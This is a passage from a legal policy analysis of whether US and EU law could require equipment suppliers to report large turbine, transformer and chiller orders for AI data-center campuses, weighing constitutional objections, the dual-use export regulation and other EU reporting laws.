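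Suppliers would reply that the share of their records the government demands matters as well as the number. Judge Engelmayer objected that the city would receive nearly everything a platform knew about its New York users. A list of all large orders would similarly cover most of a turbine maker's business. BIS could meet this objection by asking for only a few facts about each order and leaving out prices, contract terms and correspondence.

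The lack of suspicion is harder to compare. Renting out an apartment for a weekend was often illegal in New York, while buying a turbine is legal almost everywhere. Suppliers could therefore argue that BIS has nothing to investigate. The government would argue that the legality of these purchases helps its case, because courts are more tolerant of searches whose main purpose isn't to catch criminals. *Morton Salt* also supports the government, since it doesn't require an agency to suspect a violation before asking questions.

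BIS would also have to explain why targeted subpoenas aren't enough. New York had leads from neighbors' complaints. Neighbors won't complain about a campus that orders turbines five years before they start running, and BIS can't send a subpoena about a site it doesn't know exists. Engelmayer rejected the argument that bulk data would make investigations more efficient, but BIS could make the stronger argument that it has no other way to get the information early. Running a one-off survey first would help its case, particularly if the survey found sites that nobody had known about.

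The lack of prior review is the easiest defect to fix. BIS could let suppliers challenge any demand for a report before an administrative law judge, suspend penalties until the judge rules, and allow an appeal to a federal court. Few suppliers would use this procedure every quarter, but *Patel* requires only that they have the opportunity. BIS could also have the rule expire after five years unless it justifies renewing it.

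Engelmayer was also troubled that the city could pass the data to other offices and that competitors might obtain some of it through public-records requests. Section 705's criminal penalty for leaks would help BIS on these points, but it would help less if BIS reserved a broad right to share the register.

#### How much weight the Airbnb ruling carries

Engelmayer's decision was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. No higher court reviewed his reasoning, because the city and Airbnb settled in 2020 and the city replaced the law with a narrower one that requires quarterly reports and leaves out rarely booked rentals.

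A more recent appeals court decision favors the government. In *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2025), three judges of the Eleventh Circuit upheld the Corporate Transparency Act, which makes companies tell FinCEN who owns or controls them and report any change within 30 days. Judge Andrew Brasher, writing for the panel, relied on *Shultz* and held that a uniform reporting duty is reasonable if the information is limited and officials have no discretion over who must report. He also mentioned the law's limits on who may see the data. He did not discuss prior review.

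A supplier could distinguish that case because Congress wrote the duty into the Corporate Transparency Act itself, and because companies report on their own owners under that Act, whereas a turbine maker would report on its customers. The second difference matters less than it seems, because the banks in *Shultz* also reported on customers. In the Florida case on home sales, the magistrate judge who first reviewed the rule rejected a Fourth Amendment claim against reports on customers. He found that the rule was not "a 'grab-everything collection of suspicionless data'", according to National Mortgage News' *Fincen rule OK, judge says in rejecting title insurers*.

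The supplier rule would probably survive a Fourth Amendment challenge if it had a high threshold and a procedure for suppliers to object. Without that procedure, suppliers would have a reasonable chance of winning in New York and a poorer one in Florida.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, so suppliers could argue that a reporting duty is compelled speech. Home-sharing platforms and title insurers have both made this argument against reporting duties. Judge Engelmayer was not inclined to accept the platforms' claim, though he didn't fully decide it, and a Florida magistrate judge rejected the insurers' claim, according to Best Law Firms' *Texas Court Axes FinCEN's Anti-Money Laundering Rule*.

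Courts give the government more freedom to require plain facts in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require that disclosure because a business has little constitutional interest in withholding factual, uncontroversial information about the terms of its services. Such a requirement must be reasonably related to preventing deception and must not be unduly burdensome.

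A reporting requirement can violate the First Amendment, as *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* shows. A 2010 law required companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some then had to state, in reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and on their own websites, that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held in 2014, and again in 2015, that requiring this statement violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that the lenient *Zauderer* test applies to advertising and labels at the point of sale, and that the required phrase made a company take moral responsibility for the Congo war. The court left the rest of the reporting rule in force.

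A confidential list of turbine orders is different because it carries no message to the public. The same appeals court made this distinction in *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), where an investment manager objected to giving the SEC details of its holdings. The court noted that the SEC was the manager's only audience. If every confidential report to an agency needed the strictest First Amendment justification, tax returns, customs filings and bank reports would be in doubt.

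BIS could still create a problem by asking suppliers for opinions. A supplier that sold ten chillers to a company in Texas may not know whether the site is "high-risk AI infrastructure", and a rule requiring it to publish that label on its website would resemble the rule requiring the conflict-minerals statement. BIS should ask for facts and decide which sites matter.

### Trade secrets as property

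The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and trade secrets can be property. The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), concerned health and safety data Monsanto had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to get approval for its pesticides. Federal law let the agency use the data to assess competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public.

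The result depended on what the government had promised. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets, and the Court held that using or disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. The Court found no taking for data that Monsanto submitted after 1978, because the company knew the new rules and submitted the data anyway. Even for the protected years, Monsanto could not stop the agency from using or disclosing its data and could only seek compensation afterward.

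Under that reasoning, BIS would probably not commit a taking by collecting customer names, since a list that stays secret keeps its value. But if BIS published the register, or gave it to a foreign government that leaked it, suppliers would have a good claim for compensation because of Section 705's confidentiality clause. The government would argue that suppliers had notice of the clause's national defense exception.

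BIS couldn't rely on the part of *Monsanto* that went against the company, because Monsanto submitted its data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, while a turbine maker would get nothing in return for its reports. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat the ordinary sale of raisins as a special government benefit for which growers must give up property, and the same reasoning should apply to turbines. A government that expects to share the data under an international agreement would do better to send totals or site locations without the suppliers' names.

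### The Corporate Transparency Act

The Corporate Transparency Act has survived its main constitutional challenge so far, but most companies no longer have to comply with it. Congress passed it to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. It took effect on January 1, 2024, and required covered companies to give FinCEN the name, birth date, address and identity document of anyone who exercised substantial control over the company or owned at least 25% of it.

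The first objection to the Corporate Transparency Act, which required many companies to report their owners, was that Congress had no power to pass it. The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, but in March 2024 a federal court in Alabama held that merely forming a company isn't commerce. That ruling protected only the plaintiffs. In December a Texas court blocked the law nationwide, according to Mondaq's *CTA UPDATE*. The Supreme Court lifted the Texas order in January 2025, and the reporting duty returned in February.

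The Eleventh Circuit reversed the Alabama ruling that December, in the same decision the Fourth Amendment argument draws on. It held that the law regulates companies after they are formed, when they do business, and that Congress could reasonably conclude that anonymous ownership affects interstate commerce. An equipment rule would be easier to defend on this point because it would cover actual sales, often worth hundreds of millions of dollars. On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear that case and a second challenge, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026). This leaves the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in place but doesn't decide the merits.

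By then the Treasury Department had itself removed most of the duty. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. It also plans to delete the data it had collected on them, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* (2026). Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27 to overturn the exemption. They argue that FinCEN has nullified the law by exempting 99.9% of the companies it covers, according to Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026).

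The project company in sample order 1, a new Texas company with few employees and no sales, would normally have had to report its owners. An agency could then have matched its name in the turbine maker's report to the people behind it. Now that ownership record generally won't exist. The episode suggests that a supplier register could fail even if no court struck it down. If Congress wrote the duty into law but let an agency grant exemptions, a later administration could exempt nearly everyone, and opponents of the exemptions would have to sue to restore the reporting.

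### Which objections are most likely to succeed

The table ranks the objections from strongest to weakest. The ranking assumes that BIS takes comments and keeps the reports confidential but adds no procedure for objections.

| Objection | Chance of success | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Act doesn't authorize the rule | About even for the whole rule, lower for turbines and transformers alone | Section 705 mentions reports but ties them to administering the Act |
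| The reasoning is arbitrary or a pretext | Substantial | BIS's reasons may not match its interest in AI sites |
| Unreasonable search | Modest | *Shultz* favors reports above a threshold, but *Patel* favors prior review |
| Major question | Low | The rule demands information and costs little |
| Taking of trade secrets | Low | Collection alone destroys no secret, and the usual remedy is money |
| Compelled speech | Very low | The reports are factual and go only to the government |
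| Nondelegation | Very low | The Court has not struck down a statute on this ground since 1935 |

The first two objections rank highest because they don't require a judge to make new constitutional law. A court can find that BIS read the Act too broadly, or explained its reasoning badly, and leave Congress free to pass a clearer law. The court decided *Flowers* that way, without ruling on the constitutional claims. The Fourth Amendment objection would drop to low if BIS added prior review and kept the threshold high enough to exclude ordinary chiller buyers.

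Congress could remove most of the legal risk by writing the duty into a statute. Suppliers could no longer argue that BIS lacked authority or had hidden its reasons, since courts don't review Congress's laws under the Administrative Procedure Act. Their main objection would be the Fourth Amendment. A congressional finding about why the orders matter would bring the law closer to the one the Supreme Court upheld in *Shultz*.

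## The EU dual-use regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), the dual-use regulation, is the closest EU equivalent to the US Export Administration Regulations. It controls exports of goods that have both civil and military uses. A German company that ships a gas turbine to Malaysia, as in sample order 5, has to follow it. But an exporter of ordinary industrial equipment must notify the authorities only if it knows of a use connected with weapons, so knowing that a turbine will power an AI campus doesn't require it to report the order. Sales between member states, such as order 4, fall almost entirely outside the regulation.

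### Which goods and which companies

Article 2 defines dual-use items as those "which can be used for both civil and military purposes", including software, technology and anything that could help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Read literally, the definition covers a power transformer, because army bases need electricity too. Article 4, which deals with goods that aren't on the EU's control list, supports the literal reading, since officials need it to stop ordinary pumps and valves from reaching a weapons plant. A supplier could still object that this reading covers almost anything an army buys. The scope of the definition matters because the regulation's main record-keeping and information provisions refer to dual-use items in general, not just those on the list.

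An export is a shipment out of the EU's customs territory, or an electronic transfer of software or technology to someone outside it. The exporter is normally whoever, when customs accepts the export declaration, holds the contract with the foreign recipient and can decide to send the goods. In order 5 that is the German turbine maker. If the maker sold the turbine to a German trading company, which resold it to Malaysia, the trading company would be the exporter and the maker's sale would be domestic. The rules still apply if a foreign buyer takes ownership in Germany, because the EU party to the contract then counts as the exporter.

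### The control list

The regulation requires exporters to get a license, called an authorization, for anything on the common list in Annex I. The current list took effect on November 20, 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, and no general entry for power transformers, switchgear, building chillers or industrial gas turbines.

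The nearest entries cover specialized parts, materials and know-how. The turbine entry in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020), an older version of the list, concerns aircraft engines that use certain advanced technologies. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) describes a new note about controls on nickel alloys for gas turbines, including industrial ones. The 2026 list adds technology for developing certain gas turbine compressors. A German maker might therefore need a license to send compressor designs to a partner in Malaysia but not to send a finished turbine.

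The 2026 list also covers some power semiconductors that can block more than 5,000 volts, but exempts them when they are part of equipment for power transmission, distribution or energy conversion. Using these devices in grid equipment therefore doesn't create a license requirement.

Another new entry covers chips designed for data centers, which it defines to include the power and cooling facilities that serve the computers. But that definition only helps decide which chips need a license, and doesn't put transformers and chillers on the list.

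Under a general note to Annex I, an unlisted product needs a license if a listed part is its principal element and someone could feasibly remove that part for another use. A few controlled components in a 500-megawatt turbine would rarely meet that test.

The European Commission updates the list about once a year, subject to objections from the European Parliament and the Council, but it can't add turbines on its own. Under Article 17, changes must match commitments that member states have accepted in international export control groups or by ratifying relevant treaties. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the largest of these groups for industrial goods, works by consensus, so a single member can block a new control. To get around this, EU member states accepted extra commitments outside the consensus decisions in 2025 and again in April 2026.

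Member states could use the same method for equipment bought for AI sites. If they ratified an agreement that limited AI and required export controls on such equipment, the Commission would have an even clearer basis for listing it. But the list mostly describes goods by their technical features, so a turbine for a city's power station would also need a license.

### When a firm has to come forward

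Several articles require companies to give information to national authorities. The table lists the trigger for each and why an AI campus alone doesn't meet it.

| Article | Who gives information | Trigger | Why an AI campus isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exporter of unlisted goods | It knows the goods are for a specified weapons-related use | Training or running AI isn't one of those uses |
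| 5 | Exporter of unlisted surveillance goods | It knows the goods are for repression or serious human rights violations | Power and cooling equipment isn't designed for spying on people |
| 6 | Broker arranging a sale between two non-EU countries | It knows listed goods are for an Article 4 use | The equipment is mostly unlisted |
| 8 | Company giving technical help outside the EU | It knows the help concerns listed goods for an Article 4 use | The same |
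| 9 and 10 | License applicant | The goods are on a national list; under Article 10 an authority must also have warned the exporter | The main entries concern other technology |
| 11 | Company moving goods between member states | The goods are on a short sensitive list, or will leave the EU and need an export license | The equipment is neither |
| 27 | Exporter | An authority asks for its records | Nothing reaches the authority until it asks |

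Article 4 is the most important of these for heavy electrical equipment because it covers unlisted goods. It applies to three kinds of use: any use connected with developing, making or operating nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles that can carry them; military use in a country under an arms embargo; and use as parts for military goods exported illegally from the EU.

An exporter that knows its goods are for one of these uses must notify its national authority, which then decides whether to require a license. If the German maker knew that the Malaysian campus would run simulations for a nuclear weapons program, it would probably have to notify the authority, because the article covers use "in connection with" such weapons and supplying electricity to the computers arguably counts.

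The military category covers only goods that will become part of military equipment, equipment for producing or testing military goods, and unfinished products for an arms factory. A turbine that supplies power to an army's AI system does not clearly fit any of these. The buyer or the destination must also be in an embargoed country, and Malaysia is not under embargo.

The exporter's duty under Article 4 depends on what it actually knows, so suppliers have the same reason not to ask questions as they do under the knowledge tests in US law. Article 4 also lets member states require a license whenever the exporter has grounds for suspecting a listed use. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), 15 had done so by May 2026 and Belgium had done so in part, but Germany had not. A Swedish turbine exporter that saw warning signs of a weapons use would need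 a license, while a German one would not need one until it was sure of that use. Neither would have to report an order for an ordinary AI campus.

A national authority can also trigger the license requirement itself by informing an exporter that its goods "are or may be" for a listed use. The requirement applies even if the authority is uncertain or the exporter disagrees. Like BIS's letters to American companies, this power helps only with sites the authority already suspects.

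Article 5 applies the same system to surveillance goods, which it limits to items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people. This excludes turbines, even if the buyer rents computers to a secret police force. The article is still a useful model for a reporting rule because it bases the test of an exporter's knowledge on "its due diligence findings". Article 4 contains no such phrase, although the regulation's preamble calls on exporters to screen their transactions for risk.

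The duties on brokers and on companies giving technical help cover only listed goods unless a member state extends them. Fifteen states have extended the broker controls to unlisted goods, usually for weapons-related uses. Estonia's rule also covers goods whose end use or end user raises public security concerns. An Estonian dealer that arranged the sale of a used turbine from Turkey to an AI campus in Malaysia might need a license if officials saw such a concern. The application would have to give the buyer's exact location, which the regulation does not expressly require from an ordinary exporter.

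### National lists

Article 9 gives a government the best way to learn about exports of this equipment, because it lets a member state prohibit exports of unlisted dual-use goods, or require licences for them, for reasons of public security or human rights. The state must notify the Commission and the other member states and give precise reasons. By May 2026, 19 of the 27 states had adopted such controls.

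Germany's list shows how detailed these controls can be. It includes chipmaking tools and quantum computers, and its cooling entry covers cryogenic systems that work at a fraction of a degree above absolute zero, far colder than a chiller for an AI campus runs. Other entries apply only to certain buyers, such as one for metal-coating equipment bound for Iran. Germany could write a similar entry for turbines above a set size exported to large computing sites outside the EU.

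The government would have to explain how such exports affect public security. It could argue that a foreign site might be used to train AI systems for cyberattacks on Europe. Exporters would answer, as American chiller makers could, that the buyer can get a similar machine elsewhere. Controls on quantum computers suggest that governments read "public security" broadly. But turbines have no link to any threat as direct as the link between quantum computers and code-breaking.

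Article 9 also mentions only prohibitions and licenses, not reports. Germany could still require reports by issuing global licenses, which let one exporter ship a type of goods to several named customers or countries. Article 12 lets member states set reporting requirements for these licenses. Siemens Energy could hold one license for its turbine exports and report new orders every quarter, without waiting for approval of each sale.

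Licenses normally last up to two years, or up to four for large projects, but a large turbine can take more than five years to arrive. Unless required to act sooner, exporters would apply shortly before shipment. To learn of orders earlier, Germany would have to issue longer licenses, which the regulation allows, or require reporting to start when the exporter accepts an order.

Under Article 10, once the Commission has published one state's control list, another state can require a license for the same goods by informing an exporter that the goods may be for a use that threatens public security. The compilation published in July 2026 has entries from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). Finland's entries cover AI chips and the computers that contain them. If Finland added large transformers to its list, German officials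 could require a license from a German exporter without adding transformers to Germany's own list, but only after finding a suspicious sale.

### Records and the power to ask

Article 27 requires exporters to keep detailed records, including a description of the goods, the quantity, the names and addresses of the exporter and the recipient, and the end use and end user "where known". Exporters must keep the records for five years from the end of the year of export and produce them on request. For goods moving between member states, the duty covers only items on the common list, and the records must be kept for three years.

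The export record covers the facts a register would need, except the site's address if the recipient is somewhere else. But the exporter doesn't have to find out who the end user is, so if a project company keeps its tenant secret, the record won't name the tenant.

Article 28 comes closer to a power to demand order books. It requires member states to let their authorities gather information on "any order or transaction involving dual-use items". An authority therefore wouldn't have to wait for a shipment, and the article doesn't expressly limit the power to export orders. However, authorities may use it only to make sure that companies apply the regulation properly. Because the article is addressed to governments, a company's duty to answer comes from national law.

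### Enforcement, with Germany as the example

The Commission maintains the list and helps governments share information, but national authorities issue licenses, investigate companies and punish violations. Article 25 requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and leaves the amounts to each country. A turbine maker could therefore face different consequences in Germany and Italy for the same violation.

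Licensing officials see only a small part of EU exports. Member states authorized dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion in 2024, about 3% of the EU's goods exports to the rest of the world, and refused 487 transactions, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). Most ordinary turbines and transformers fall outside that 3%.

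Germany's licensing authority is the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), which can request information under section 23 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act. An extract published by the Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, lists BAFA, the customs offices and the bank itself among the authorities with this power. They can demand the information they need to monitor compliance with foreign trade law, including EU law, and ask to see business records. Anyone who takes part in foreign trade, directly or indirectly, has to answer. A transformer maker that sells to a German trading company for resale abroad could therefore receive a request.

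Section 23 covers much more than exports. Respectus' translation of the *Foreign Trade and Payments Act* (2013) defines foreign trade as trade in goods, services, capital and payments with foreign territories, and German law counts other EU countries as foreign. The definition therefore includes imports, loans from abroad and sales to Sweden, but not a German supplier's sale of a transformer to a campus in Frankfurt, because both parties are in Germany.

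BAFA's powers are less clear for unlisted turbines. Article 4 requires exporters to report certain uses of unlisted goods, so BAFA can reasonably check whether a turbine maker has done so. That could justify asking about its recent exports, its customers and what it knows about their sites. Requiring it to report every future order would be harder to justify, because BAFA must be able to show that it needs the information to monitor compliance. Few buyers of large turbines are plausible weapons makers, so a court would probably want a narrower request. A permanent register would need a separate German ordinance.

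Austria's minister can similarly demand reports and evidence at any time to monitor compliance, and can inspect books and warehouses if nothing else would work, according to JUSLINE's *§ 63 AußWG 2011 Allgemeine Kontrollmaßnahmen* (2011). The phrase "at any time" would help a government that wanted repeated reports, but the purpose is again to monitor compliance.

The German Act's administrative fines go up to €500,000 for some violations and €30,000 for the rest. A company that refused to answer BAFA would probably face the lower maximum. German exporters have a stronger reason than the fine to cooperate, since BAFA also decides on licenses for their other products.

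### Sample order 5: a German turbine for Malaysia

Suppose the German maker accepts the order in December 2026 and ships the turbine in 2031. When it signs, it has to check that the turbine isn't on the EU or German list and consider what it knows about the project company's plans. If it knows only that the campus will train commercial AI models, it notifies nobody, even if those models will be the most powerful in the world.

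BAFA could intervene at any point before shipment. If it had intelligence that the campus would help design missiles for carrying nuclear warheads, it could inform the maker and require a license. The maker would then have to name the end user and the end use, normally in a signed statement. Without such intelligence, BAFA could still use section 23 to ask about the order, but it would first need to know or guess that the order existed.

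In 2031 the maker files an export declaration with customs, as it would for any goods leaving the EU. This is probably when the authorities first learn of the sale, more than four years after the maker did. If customs officials have information pointing to a weapons use, Article 21 lets them hold the turbine while they consult the licensing authority. The consultation normally takes up to 10 working days, or 30 in exceptional cases. The maker must then keep its records until the end of 2036.

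Germany could move the first report to 2026 by adding large turbines to its national list and requiring reports when orders are placed. The report might not name a tenant, since the project company may not have found one yet.

### Sample order 4: a German transformer for Sweden

The transformer never leaves the EU's customs territory, so the sale isn't an export and the duty in Article 4 doesn't apply.

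Article 11 covers some transfers between member states. It requires a license for the especially sensitive goods in Annex IV, a short subset of the common list. The common list doesn't include ordinary transformers, so Annex IV doesn't either. A member state can also require a license for other goods going to a second member state, but only if the sender or the authority knows they will then leave the EU, the export would itself need a license, and nobody will process the goods along the way. A transformer that stays at a Swedish campus meets neither of the first two conditions.

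One paragraph of Article 11 lets member states demand information about transfers within the EU without requiring a license. It covers only information security products, such as encryption equipment, but it is a useful precedent because it shows that the EU has accepted a reporting-only duty on internal trade for at least one class of goods. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the regulation to extend this power to transformers.

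BAFA could use section 23 to ask the German maker about the sale, since Sweden counts as foreign territory, but it would struggle to justify the request. Selling an unlisted transformer to Sweden requires no license, so BAFA would have no rule to enforce unless it suspected that the buyer planned to send the transformer on to a weapons site.

### Why the treaty basis matters

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power. The preamble to the dual-use regulation cites Article 207(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns the common commercial policy, the EU's trade policy toward the rest of the world. Under the test that the EU's Court of Justice applied in the 2013 Daiichi Sankyo case, a measure belongs to that policy if it relates specifically to international trade, meaning that it is essentially intended to promote, facilitate or govern that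 trade and has direct and immediate effects on it.

A duty to report turbine exports to Malaysia should pass this test, but a duty to report every transformer sold inside the EU would be less likely to, because its purpose would be to find AI sites in Europe. A supplier or a member state could ask the Court to annul the transformer duty for lack of a proper legal basis.

The Commission could answer that Article 11 already covers transfers within the EU under the same treaty basis. But the regulation's preamble ties the controls on those transfers to export controls and international obligations. It says that dual-use goods can move freely inside the EU because there is a common system of export controls. The remaining internal controls rely on a treaty exception that lets member states restrict trade with each other for reasons such as public security.

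The preamble's best support for an AI register comes from nuclear safeguards. Member states have agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency to provide information on transfers of specified nuclear equipment, and controls on transfers within the EU help them do so. If member states made a similar promise in an AI agreement, the Commission could argue that it needed reports on sales within the EU to keep that promise. The comparison is limited because nuclear equipment is specialized and already on the control list, while transformers are neither. The argument would be stronger for a short list of equipment designed for AI sites than for all large transformers.

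The Commission can propose changes as part of its evaluation of the whole regulation, which it announced in June 2026 and must complete by September 2028. In a public consultation due to close on October 15, it asked whether the regulation was still fit for purpose, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). The Commission will also examine whether the rules have kept unnecessary burdens on legitimate trade to a minimum, according to *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation* from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. Exporters could cite that aim to oppose a new reporting requirement for unlisted goods.

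A revised regulation could still require exporters to report large turbine orders when they accept them, which would close the gap of more than four years in order 5. Order 4 needs a different legal basis, most obviously the EU's power to regulate its single market.

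## EU laws that reach sales inside the single market

No EU law would make the German manufacturer in sample order 4 report the transformer when it takes the order, though several laws cover part of the sale. Trade statistics would normally record the buyer's tax number once the transformer ships, and the operator of the Swedish campus would have to report on the site after it opens. The European Commission could demand the manufacturer's order book in a competition inquiry. The EU also has a law for supply emergencies, but it covers information about what factories can produce, not who is buying.

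### The emergency act

The European Union's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024) is a response to the COVID-19 pandemic, when member states put up barriers to trade with each other and the EU lacked an overview of its own manufacturing capacity. It covers goods in the single market, with exceptions that include medicines, semiconductors and defense products. The exclusion for energy items, listed in EUR-Lex's official summary, *EU internal market emergency measures*, does not appear to exempt transformers and turbines, because the Act uses the definitions in EU energy tax law, which cover fuels and electricity but not the equipment that produces or carries them.

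The Act's powers to question suppliers apply only after the Council, which represents the member states' governments, declares vigilance mode or emergency mode. Vigilance mode is for a threat that could become an emergency within six months, and emergency mode is for a crisis that is already severely disrupting trade or supply chains. Each lasts up to six months, and the Council can extend it repeatedly.

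The Council would also have to list large transformers as goods that are irreplaceable or indispensable to vital services or the economy. It could plausibly do so, since hospitals and factories depend on them. It would be harder to show that there was a crisis, which the Act defines as an "exceptional, unexpected and sudden" event. A shortage caused by years of rising demand doesn't fit that definition well, though a cyberattack that destroyed dozens of transformers would.

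In vigilance mode, national authorities monitor the supply chain and can ask companies for information, but the companies don't have to answer. In emergency mode, the Commission must also start with a voluntary request. If companies don't answer or their answers are inadequate, the Commission can adopt a formal act and send each company an individual decision with a deadline of up to 20 working days. The company must then answer or explain why it can't.

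A company may refuse if answering could significantly disrupt its operations. The Act's preamble also gives the risk of breaching a non-disclosure agreement as a valid reason, if the law of a non-EU country governs the contract. BIS does not accept this reason in its own surveys.

Even a full answer would probably not identify the Swedish campus. The Commission can ask only about production capacity and stocks, output expected over the next three months, and disruptions or shortages. The German maker could answer that it will finish four large transformers that quarter without naming any buyers. If the Swedish transformer were two years from completion, it wouldn't appear in the three-month forecast. The Commission could argue that it needs to know who has reserved the factory's output to understand a shortage, but it would have to show that the names were strictly necessary for choosing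 a remedy. It couldn't ask the project company instead, because the Act allows these requests only to companies that can make or distribute the listed goods or their components.

A company that ignores the request faces no fine. The Act allows fines, of up to €100,000, only for companies that expressly accept a priority order from the Commission and then break it deliberately or through gross negligence. The Commission must also erase the answers once it no longer needs them for their original purpose, so it couldn't use them to build a lasting register.

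### Information requests to chip companies

The European Union's *Chips Act* (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1781*) gives the Commission a stronger power over semiconductor companies. In June 2026 the Commission proposed replacing it with *Chips Act 2.0*, partly because the existing system relies heavily on voluntary information outside a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 to strengthen semiconductor ecosystem*.

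| | Emergency act | Chips Act of 2023 | Chips Act 2.0 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the Commission can require information | After the Council declares an emergency and voluntary requests fall short | After the Council declares a chip crisis | Also before a crisis, if there is a risk of serious disruption |
| Who can receive a request | Makers and distributors of listed goods | Companies in the semiconductor supply chain | The same, but before a crisis it exempts companies that join an industry data platform |
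| What it can ask | Capacity, stocks, three months' output and disruptions | Production capabilities, capacity and disruptions | The same in a crisis; before one, whatever is necessary to assess the risk |
| Maximum fine for not answering | None | €300,000 | €300,000 |

The main change is that the Commission could request information before a crisis. The proposal doesn't list the topics these early requests can cover, so the Commission could ask a chipmaker which customers had reserved its output if it needed the names to judge the risk of a shortage. A similar power over transformer makers could reveal orders four years before delivery.

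Neither version covers transformer makers, because a company doesn't join the semiconductor supply chain just by selling equipment to chip factories or data centers. The Commission chose this narrow scope partly to keep the proposal proportionate. Extending the approach to power equipment would require a new law.

If a non-EU government requested information about an EU company's chip business, the proposal would also require the company to give the Commission the same information. A similar rule for power equipment would let the Commission see what Siemens Energy had told BIS in a survey. But the proposal would let the Commission share companies' answers with non-EU governments only in aggregated form, which would not be enough for an international agreement that depended on checking individual sites.

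The Commission's descriptions of its other recent initiatives don't suggest a reporting duty for equipment makers. The Cloud and AI Development Act, part of the same package as Chips Act 2.0, aims to encourage new data centers. The Industrial Accelerator Act, proposed in March 2026, concerns manufacturing capacity and industrial emissions. A December 2025 paper on economic security sets out policy and can't bind companies by itself. The grids package from the same month focuses on planning networks and speeding up permits. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and models, not the power equipment used to run them.

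### Production and trade statistics

Manufacturers already have to report their production under the EU's 2019 regulation on European business statistics. An annual survey called Prodcom collects the quantity and value of each product they sold. It has a separate code for liquid-filled transformers rated above 10,000 kilovolt-amperes, so the German maker's sales would appear in a fairly specific category. The survey doesn't collect customers' names because its purpose is to measure industrial output.

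Trade statistics provide more information, because goods moving between member states need no customs declaration and companies whose cross-border sales exceed a national threshold instead file monthly returns under a system called Intrastat. Since 2022, a return for goods sent to another member state has included the buyer's VAT number, the product code, the value and the destination country. The return for order 4 would therefore normally identify the Swedish project company, but only after the transformer left Germany. VAT rules also require sellers to list their business customers in other member states, but not to describe the goods. A transformer sold from a German factory to a campus in Frankfurt would appear in neither filing.

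Officials could not search Intrastat returns for AI sites, because EU law restricts confidential statistical data to statistical purposes unless the company clearly agrees to another use. A statistics office could publish the value of transformers sent to Sweden but, like the US Census Bureau, could not tell a regulator which Swedish company had bought the largest one.

### The data center reporting scheme

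The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires member states to collect information from the owners and operators of data centers whose computers can draw at least 500 kilowatts. An AI campus would easily exceed that threshold. The directive exempts sites used only for defense or civil protection.

Data centre operators report each site's name, owner, municipality, opening date, floor area and installed power. They also report its energy and water use, waste heat recovery, renewable energy and data traffic. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May for the previous calendar year. Reporting in the first round was incomplete. The EU database shows the public only combined figures, because the Commission's 2024 rules keep data on individual sites confidential.

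The scheme places no duty on suppliers. The Swedish operator would first report the year after its campus opened, perhaps several years after the German maker took the transformer order. Its report would not have to name the AI developer renting the computers. The EU would have to require reports from the planning stage to get early warning. That might be easier than involving suppliers, because the campus developer already knows the site and its intended power.

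### Competition inquiries

The Commission's strongest existing way to obtain order 4 is competition law. Regulation 1/2003 lets it investigate a whole industry if prices or trade patterns suggest that something is restricting competition. It can order companies to provide information and fine them up to 1% of annual turnover if they refuse.

The Commission fined makers of gas-insulated switchgear about €750 million in 2007 and transformer makers €67.6 million in 2009 for running cartels that divided up markets. If it investigated today's long delivery queues, it could reasonably ask who had ordered what, because order books might show that companies were sharing out customers.

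The Commission could use suppliers' answers only for competition purposes, and it would have to explain its questions. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a large information request to a cement maker because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely. If the Commission asked which transformers were for AI sites, it would need to give a reason connected to competition.

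The Data Act of 2023 also lets public bodies request company data in cases of exceptional need. Outside a public emergency, the data must be essential to a specific task the law already assigns to the body, and the body must have tried other ways to get it. Finding AI sites is not currently such a task. In November 2025 the Commission proposed limiting these requests to public emergencies.

### The treaty basis for a new duty

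If the European Parliament and the Council adopted a regulation requiring manufacturers to report every large transformer ordered for a site in the EU, a member state could ask the Court of Justice to annul it. A supplier could also challenge it in a national court, which could refer the question of its validity to the Court of Justice. The judges would first ask whether the treaties gave the EU the power to adopt it.

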